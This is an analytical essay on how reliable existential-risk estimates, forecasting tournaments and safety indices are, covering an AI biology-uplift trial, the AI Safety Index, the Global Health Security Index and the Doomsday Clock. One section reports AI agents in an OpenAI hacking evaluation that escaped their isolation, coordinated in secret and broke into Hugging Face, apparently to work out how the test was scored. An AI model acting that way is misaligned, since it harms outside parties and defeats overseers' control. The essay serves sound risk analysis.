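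Structured methods try to improve the judgements before combining them. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's reasons and then answer again. An interviewer can also press people to think through scenarios. David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and at first they disputed that it could happen. After he asked for a fundamental reason why not and had them describe such a disease, only one still called it impossible. His questions may have helped the others think more clearly, but he may also have talked them into it.

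Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, are poorly suited to estimating the risk of extinction because no one who bet on it could survive to collect. They might be more useful for near misses, such as an asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit.

Seth Baum's reply to Beard and colleagues, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute introduces in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, argued that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this in their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but said that researchers in the field could easily improve both rigour and accessibility. One easy improvement is training, since a few hours can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who publish estimates mention having done any.

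### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments normally work because participants soon find out who was right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to know which near-term events are relevant.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. They answered up to 172 questions in four stages, explaining their forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Because FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, it rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate guesses about what other participants would predict.

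According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

The two groups came closest on nuclear war and disagreed most, in percentage points, on AI. In the comments on the announcement, a reader compared the superforecasters' medians with Ord's estimates:

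| Danger | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters' because his include catastrophes that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery. That difference is unlikely to explain why his estimate for pathogens is more than 300 times theirs. Someone who trusts Ord would spend far more on preventing engineered pandemics than on preventing nuclear war, while someone who trusts the superforecasters might do the reverse.

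Estimates of small probabilities are also very sensitive to wording. In a separate FRI survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages. An FRI employee wrote in the comments that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but the tournament hadn't tested this. Even a much smaller effect could change a 1% estimate into one in a thousand.

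### Why the debate changed so few minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other, despite four months of discussion and payments for good arguments. It suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

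Some participants blamed the format, which had them argue in written comments with mostly anonymous teammates. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted calls to discuss people's assumptions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so a better-run debate might have narrowed the gap a little. The experts who took part also weren't a random sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup.

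In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. This is a sensible way to use the disagreement, because both sides can check their views before 2100.

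### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, FRI could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
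| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had done better on all four questions. Someone who had trusted both groups equally could now reasonably favour the experts on AI by between 2 and 4 to 1, the ratio for a single question. Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, when one surprise, faster progress in language models, probably explains them all.

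The experts were also too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps the experts did better on AI only because they expected faster progress in general.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than assuming current trends would continue.

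FRI also found no significant link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction. The scores are a reason to expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, but they don't settle whether the risk of extinction is nearer 6% or 1%. A forecaster could have predicted the olympiad result exactly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI systems that capable.

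### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the risks are usually overstated. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that published estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude and sometimes rest on very little evidence. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which the largest risk claims tend to be about the dangers that are hardest to examine.

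The review by Beard and colleagues supports the second point, at least for AI. The first is plausible because a guess of 5% can be too low by at most a factor of 20, since no probability exceeds 100%, but it can be too high by a factor of millions. People who know little about a danger may choose a figure between 1% and 10% because it sounds moderate, even though the evidence might fit a far smaller one equally well.

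However, even if an estimate might be a million times too high, the average risk can still be substantial. If someone thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million, their average is about 5%. For an average of 0.1%, they would need to be about 99% confident in the lower figure. Thin evidence rarely justifies that much confidence, so Thorstad's criticism is a better argument against a precise 10% than for a figure near zero.

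### Can a low probability justify action?

Reducing even a very small existential risk might be worthwhile, because losing the whole future would be so bad. Thorstad quotes a famous version of this argument, in which Bostrom reasons that if there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million of them.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such calculations confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in one period, ignore the background risk from other sources, and neglect how populations change. The first two mistakes make a large difference. Reaching 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each would take about a billion people at a time for a billion years. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to last about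 100 centuries, which gives 10<sup>11</sup> lives at that population. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

A higher background risk reduces the value further. At 10% per century, the same small cut is worth only 100 lives, because humanity probably won't last long anyway. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), this is why Thorstad thinks people who care about existential risk should stop trying to convince everyone that it is high.

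A *Summary* of the paper points out that Thorstad's argument assumes we aren't in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls permanently. If there is even a 1% chance that humanity gets through such a period and then survives for a billion years, the small cut is worth about a million lives. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call survival for that long either very likely or very unlikely. Thorstad's critics have a good point, since nobody knows what the risk will be in 500 years.

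Critics also have trouble with very large numbers. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives 10<sup>52</sup> as an example of how many people could live in the future. With a number that size, almost any action with a minute chance of helping appears to be worth almost any sacrifice. But the action might also have a minute chance of doing harm, and nobody can estimate either chance well enough to compare them.

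A more modest argument doesn't depend on counting future people. The sceptics in FRI's follow-up put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%. If AI had that chance of killing everyone, the expected loss among 8 billion people would be nearly 10 million lives. That is enough to justify serious work on prevention, though not every proposal.

### Can a chatbot teach a beginner to make a virus?

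Some warnings include claims that researchers can test on a small scale. One is that AI will help people with little training make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim in a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience.

Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its published genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that researchers often use in gene therapy. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual filters against dangerous questions. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

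Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.6 (a considerable help). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

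The chatbots often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. This makes sense for skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, which are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, whereas forecasters in the earlier tournament had underestimated how well it would do on written tests.

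The trial is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much less informative about experienced scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a complete project. AI has improved a great deal since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Until somebody repeats the trial with newer models, it is a useful baseline but not a reason to relax DNA screening.

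### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 bears on the warning that AI systems might escape human control. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack computers. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

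METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

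The incident supports several specific warnings. The agents got around their isolation, cooperated in large numbers and harmed an outsider that nobody had told them to attack. They apparently did this to understand their test better, which resembles AIShield's example of a system that eradicates malaria by eradicating mammals. OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended, which also matters for proposals that rely on developers to notice trouble and shut a system down.

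But the incident doesn't test the whole argument for extinction risk. It gives no evidence that the agents had a long-term plan to take power, or that they could have survived a determined effort to stop them. OpenAI contained them once it knew. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were supposed to break into computers, though not that target. A customer-service system in the same situation might behave differently.

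It is also impossible to judge from one incident how common such behaviour is. One break-in in ten similar tests by OpenAI would be alarming in a different way from one in ten thousand. Companies could make the next incident more informative by reporting how many tests they run, as well as the ones that go wrong. Even so, anybody who thought AI agents would never break out of a test and attack a real company was mistaken, and should now take the graver warnings at least somewhat more seriously.

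### What signatures can show

Open letters are a much weaker kind of evidence, although they get a lot of attention. A signature shows that someone was willing to support a statement in public, but not how likely they think the danger is. The median expert in the tournament, at 6%, and the median superforecaster, at 1%, could both sign a statement that preventing extinction should be a priority.

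The number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people declined. Suppose 1,000 members of a profession of 50,000 sign a letter. The share of the profession that is worried could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on how many worried members didn't sign. A survey of 400 members chosen at random would give a better estimate, provided most of them answered. Signatures also aren't independent judgements, since people sign partly because someone they admire already has.

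A signature on a warning is stronger evidence of sincere concern when the signer risks more by signing. An AI engineer who calls for a pause may be risking a career. A chief executive who signs a general warning risks less, and might benefit if the warning makes the company's products seem more powerful or leads to rules that burden smaller competitors. Neither sincerity nor self-interest shows whether a warning is correct, so a reader also has to look at the signers' reasons.

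The weight of a warning also depends on whether the people who sign it have relevant knowledge. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether current methods make AI systems obey instructions, but may know little about whether China would keep a treaty. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement combines a technical concern with a demand for prohibition, and a signatory could be an expert on only one of these.

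Open letters are most useful for refuting the claim that no serious expert is worried. A few well-informed signatories are enough to do that, and thousands more add almost nothing. Campaigners who want to show that most experts agree with them should commission a proper survey instead.

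## How reliable are their indices and scorecards?

Some organisations publish scores as well as warnings. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, NTI helps to score countries on epidemic readiness, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock for the world. A good score is more informative than a list of signatures because readers can ask what would raise or lower it, but a number can look more exact than the judgements behind it.

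### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The indicators include whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it has published a whistleblowing policy.

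Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains closest to their expertise. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the grades into numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on, with 0.3 more for a plus and 0.3 less for a minus). It averaged the reviewers' numbers for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

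The Future of Life Institute hopes to change companies' behaviour as well as describe it. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), a summary of the second edition, says that competition can push companies to put profits before safety, and that the reviews should improve their incentives.

In the table below, the fourth column is a recalculation from the published domain letters:

| Company | Published score | Published letter | Average of its six domain letters | Answered the survey |
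| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.55 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.05 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.57 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.68 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 | No |

Anthropic's letters, for example, are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55. Every recalculated average is lower than the published score, apparently because the institute rounds down when it converts scores into letters. Anthropic's published score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but was converted to a C+. An F can be anything from zero to just under 0.7, so most of the difference between xAI and Mistral doesn't show in their letters.

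### Does the order depend on the weights?

The institute counts each domain as one sixth of the total, which is a choice that someone could reasonably dispute. These are the letters for the top three companies:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
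| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

OpenAI never has a better letter than Anthropic, and Google DeepMind never has a better letter than OpenAI. So no set of weights can change their order, although some would produce ties. The level of the scores is a different matter:

| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All domains equal | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
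| Existential safety counts for half | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.57 |
| Information sharing counts for half | 2.85 | 2.34 | 2.25 |

In the last two rows, the other five domains share the remaining half of the weight equally. Anthropic would get a C in the second row and a B- in the third for the same conduct. It is therefore much safer to conclude that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI than that it deserves a C+.

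Risk assessment is the one exception, though the letter grades don't show it. Both companies have a C+ there, but the institute says that OpenAI leads. Because the grade is the same, OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4, whereas Anthropic leads by an average of 0.38 across all six domains. If the other five domains kept equal weights, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment made up more than half of the total.

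Averaging has a bigger drawback for readers who care mainly about extinction, because high grades in other domains can hide a failing grade in existential safety. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.33, a B+. Publishing a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) is good, but it can't make up for having no plan to control a superintelligent system. The existential safety row is more useful to these readers than the average, and no company gets more than a D+ in it.

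### What the grades leave out

The reviewers depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute admits it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it is hard to distinguish a company that behaves badly from one that publishes little. Some important practices don't get a grade. For example, companies rarely reveal how much they spend protecting their models from thieves, so the index has no indicator for it.

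The survey makes this problem worse. The five companies that answered it in 2026 took the first five places. The same was true of the winter edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), when the five included xAI but not Meta. Meta then started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. This doesn't prove that answering the survey raises a grade, because Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot had generated sexual images of children. But a company that answers has more chances to earn credit, so some of the gap between the top and the bottom may come from whether companies answered the survey.

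Answering the survey is also one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Another is endorsing the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the institute published. A company with excellent safeguards could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about a ban.

The effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score and could add at most about 0.14. That is too little to change the order of the top three, but it could easily decide fifth place. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had answered the survey and its chief executive had signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud had done neither. The recalculation from letter grades puts Alibaba Cloud ahead.

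Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers on the panel share significant concerns about advanced AI. Two of them lead advocacy groups. David Krueger founded Evitable, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which co-sponsored California's 2025 AI safety law. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing that law. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Revanur graded the domain where this criticism appeared.

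The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, and six of the seven hold university posts. A panel worried about the risks is likely to mark every company more harshly, which affects the grades more than the ranking. A more serious concern is that reviewers may favour companies that agree with them about regulation. Publishing each reviewer's grades, even without names, would help readers check for this.

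It would also show how seriously to take small changes. Between the last two editions, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and its letter grade fell from C+ to C in the institute's table, though the institute's text gives the 2.28 as a C+. If five reviewers graded one of the six domains and one of them lowered OpenAI's grade by a whole letter, its overall score would drop by 1/5 × 1/6, or about 0.03. Two reviewers had also left the panel and one had joined, and the institute had added indicators for military use and serious incidents. So we can learn almost nothing about OpenAI from this downgrade.

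Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. The company has a point about one indicator, which measures whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms. Mistral got an F in five of the six domains, partly because it hadn't published a safety framework, which a developer of open-weight models can still do.

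The institute defends having no fixed weights by arguing that experts should emphasise whatever they think is most critical, though it concedes that this makes the grades less consistent. Its stronger defence is that it publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, including the companies' survey answers, so a reader who distrusts the panel can check it and grade the companies differently.

The written comments may be more useful than the letter grades. Reviewers gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade of any company, based on evidence up to 3 June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't refute the grade, which was for the breadth of OpenAI's testing and its use of outside testers, but it shows how much a grade can leave out. In the same edition, the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using its models internally before putting them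 into wide internal use, which was much closer to the actual problem.

### The Global Health Security Index meets a pandemic

NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit released the Global Health Security Index in late 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, and the average was about 40. Within months, COVID-19 tested the index in a way that few such indices are ever tested.

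The index seemed to fail badly. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020, then combined the four rankings. America came 32nd and Britain 35th. New Zealand, only 35th in the world on the index, came first. The correlation between the combined ranking and the index's ranking was −0.41, where +1 would mean that they agreed perfectly and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

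That test was crude. A quarter of each country's result depended on the share of known patients who had recovered, which Abbey and colleagues put at an impossible 124% for New Zealand and at 0.45% for Britain, which evidently wasn't counting recoveries. But on deaths alone, America still came 29th of the 36 and Britain 33rd, so bad recovery figures don't explain the whole result.

Other early studies found little support for the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (2020) found a weak positive correlation (0.31) between countries' scores and their deaths per million up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths, when a useful index should predict fewer. By October 2022, most published tests had concluded that the index failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed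 countries fared worse in COVID-19*.

Part of the trouble was timing. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared scores with death rates in Britain and the major countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55), as the index's makers would have expected. A likely explanation is that the virus reached some well-connected western countries first, so death counts that stopped in May 2020 partly reflected when it had arrived.

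### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Two other distortions affect comparisons across the world. Well-prepared countries tend to have good laboratories and death records, so they count more of the people who die. They also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. An invented example shows how much difference this can make:

| Per 100,000 people | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
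| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported deaths | 100 | 20 |
| Actual deaths | 100 | 60 |
| Deaths to be expected from its age structure | 200 | 30 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.5 | 2 |

Judged by reported deaths, the poorly prepared country appears to have done five times better than the better-prepared one. Correcting for unreported deaths narrows the gap, but only correcting for age reverses it. After the age correction, the poorly prepared country has done four times worse.

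Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made both corrections for 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal conditions. Then they calculated, for each country,

ratio = excess deaths / Σ (*u<sub>i</sub>* × *n<sub>i</sub>*)

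where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the American COVID-19 death rate at age *i* and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of people of that age in the country. The denominator is the number of deaths that the country would have had at American rates. A ratio above 1 means that it did worse than America after allowing for age.

Before the age correction, the index had almost no correlation with excess deaths (0.11). After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. When Ledesma and colleagues also allowed for national income, a score five points higher was associated with an age-corrected death ratio 0.21 lower, which is about 12% of the average ratio of 1.79.

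*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found a similar pattern 300 days after each country's first case. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. The researchers found no clear link after correcting for missing data. When they also corrected for age, higher scores went with fewer deaths, but this result was only just distinguishable from no effect.

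So the early verdict was too harsh, but the later studies don't fully vindicate the index. Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition for their main analysis and the 2019 edition only as a check. The 2019 edition is a fairer test of prediction, because by 2021 the index's makers had seen over a year of the pandemic.

The result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and the link disappeared when they tried estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They say the alternatives rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which is a sensible reason to distrust them. But in countries with poor death records, every estimate comes from a model, and it is hard to prove which model is best.

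This choice matters more because the researchers weren't independent. They came from Brown University, the Gates Foundation and NTI, according to the GHS Index's website, and NTI helped to create the index. To their credit, they reported the analyses that went against them. Abbey and most of his colleagues worked at Johns Hopkins, whose health security centre also helped to create the index, yet they published one of its worst results. An affiliation is a reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't show who is right.

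### What the health index was measuring

Even a correlation of −0.39 means that the index accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries (0.39 squared). The parts of the index also differ greatly:

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
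| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 |
| Practising response plans | −0.12 |
| Number and training of epidemiologists | −0.11 |

The best predictors are general signs of a well-run country. Several measures specific to epidemics are barely related to deaths, at least before adjusting for income. A total score can predict an outcome even if improving one of its components would change nothing. A health minister who hired epidemiologists to raise the country's score would be relying on one of its least supported measures. Epidemiologists could still be useful, but they may help little without a government able to act on what they find.

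PHCC, a public-health research and communication centre in New Zealand, reports that before COVID-19, the share of all deaths caused by infectious disease was 4.8% lower for every ten extra points on the 2019 index. This supports the index only mildly, because rich countries tend to have both higher scores and fewer deaths from infection. In a later PHCC briefing, the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality in places that weren't islands, but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands. New Zealand could close its borders and keep the virus out for a long time. A country with busy land borders can't easily do this, so one scale may not suit both.

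### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Clock, usually once a year. Its members discuss recent events and consult the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which includes several Nobel laureates. They then agree on how close the world is to midnight, which stands for catastrophe. In January 2026 they chose 85 seconds, four seconds closer than in 2025 and the closest ever.

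The main objection is that a second on the Clock has no defined meaning. The board doesn't equate 85 seconds with any probability of nuclear war, or four seconds with any increase in it. The starting point was arbitrary too. When the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the first Clock for a magazine cover in 1947, she put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because it looked right. In 1991, after the Cold War, the board moved them back to 17 minutes. That is 12 times as far from midnight as 85 seconds, but it doesn't mean the world is now 12 times as dangerous.

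A second problem with comparisons over time is that the early Clock was about nuclear weapons, whereas the board now also considers climate change, biological threats and AI. The board could therefore move the hands closer to midnight even if the nuclear danger hadn't changed. The Clock is also slow to respond. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over before the Bulletin could have reacted.

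The Bulletin presents the Clock as a metaphor meant to get people talking about these dangers, not as a forecast. It works well enough for that purpose, and the board's written statement gives reasons that readers can examine. But it is a mistake to treat the setting as a measurement, because neither a nuclear war nor a 2026 without catastrophe would show whether 85 seconds was a better choice than 300.

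### What would make an index testable?

An index is testable if it states beforehand what should happen more or less often where the score is high. The Global Health Security Index came close to this. A higher score should go with fewer deaths in an epidemic, so researchers could check whether it did, and whether it predicted deaths better than national income alone, which is much easier to look up. The index would have been easier to test if it had specified in 2019 how to count the deaths, because much of the later argument was about that.

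The Bulletin's board could keep the Clock and also publish its members' estimates of how likely certain events are within a year, such as a nuclear test or an exchange of fire between two nuclear-armed states. These events are common enough, or at least clear enough, that someone could eventually score the board's accuracy. The estimates still wouldn't show how likely extinction is, for the same reasons that the 2022 forecasting tournament was so hard to judge.

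A quantity with a defined unit can still be too small to verify by observation. Stuart Russell, who has served on the AI Safety Index panel, wants companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. This is a much clearer demand than a grade of B+, but even a thousand years of operation without a loss of control would show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual risk was below about 0.3%. A company would have to support the rest of the claim with an argument about how its system works.

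A more practical test of the AI Safety Index would be whether companies with better grades go on to have fewer serious incidents, after allowing for how many people use their products. The index gives credit for reporting incidents, so a careful company may look dangerous because it finds and discloses more of them. To avoid this mistake, which spoiled the early COVID-19 studies, independent inspectors would need to apply the same definition of an incident to every company.

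Nine companies is also a very small sample. If grades were related to incidents as strongly as the health index was related to deaths, a single comparison of nine companies would detect the link only about one time in six. Combining several editions would help, but less than grading new companies would, because most of the companies would be the same each time.

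## Have such organisations changed anything?

Nine companies is a small sample, but a historian who asks whether a campaign produced a particular treaty has only one case. Nobody can observe how the 1980s would have gone without the peace movement. Campaigns also tend to grow when an issue is already in the news, so a big campaign and a new law may both result from the same alarming event. The people who know most about a decision aren't neutral either, since campaigners want successes to show their supporters and politicians rarely like to admit that a campaign changed their minds.

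Researchers mostly use two methods. In process tracing, they follow a single decision step by step, looking for evidence that would probably exist if the campaign influenced the decision and probably wouldn't otherwise. In case comparison, they look at similar campaigns that had different results and ask what else differed.

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 30% chance that a campaign made the difference. If it did, she has a 40% chance of finding a government memo that shows it. If it didn't, she has only a 5% chance of finding such a memo. Finding one raises her estimate from 30% to 77%, but not finding one lowers it only to 21%. A good document can come close to settling the question, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the campaign didn't make the difference, especially in a secretive country.

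### Pugwash and missile defence

The best case that the Pugwash Conferences changed anything concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s some American scientists came to think these defences were dangerous. An enemy could overwhelm them cheaply by building more warheads, which would speed up the arms race. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would face only a weak, disorganised retaliation.

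In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that the Americans convinced Soviet scientists of this at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it, and that the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two defended sites.

The evidence for the first step is good. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who saw him before and after credited those meetings with the change. When Pugwash began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear strategy, so he probably wouldn't have changed his view as soon without Pugwash.

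The second step is harder to establish. The scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, who noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. But hardly any record survives of what advice the leaders received. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes from Russian Peace and Democracy, mentions that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. As in the example of the missing memo, the lack of records is only weak evidence against Evangelista's account.

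The main rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had already concluded that missile defence wouldn't work. If so, they could get an agreement with America by giving up something they didn't want. They could also have heard the strategic argument from American officials. The surviving evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

The treaty did little to slow the arms race, since the Soviet arsenal kept growing after 1972, but it made later negotiations easier. A 1972 draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It is safer to credit Pugwash with a plausible contribution to one of them, which would still be a good result for meetings first funded by one businessman.

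### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York. That autumn, voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. But the Senate rejected a freeze resolution, President Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the two governments never negotiated a freeze.

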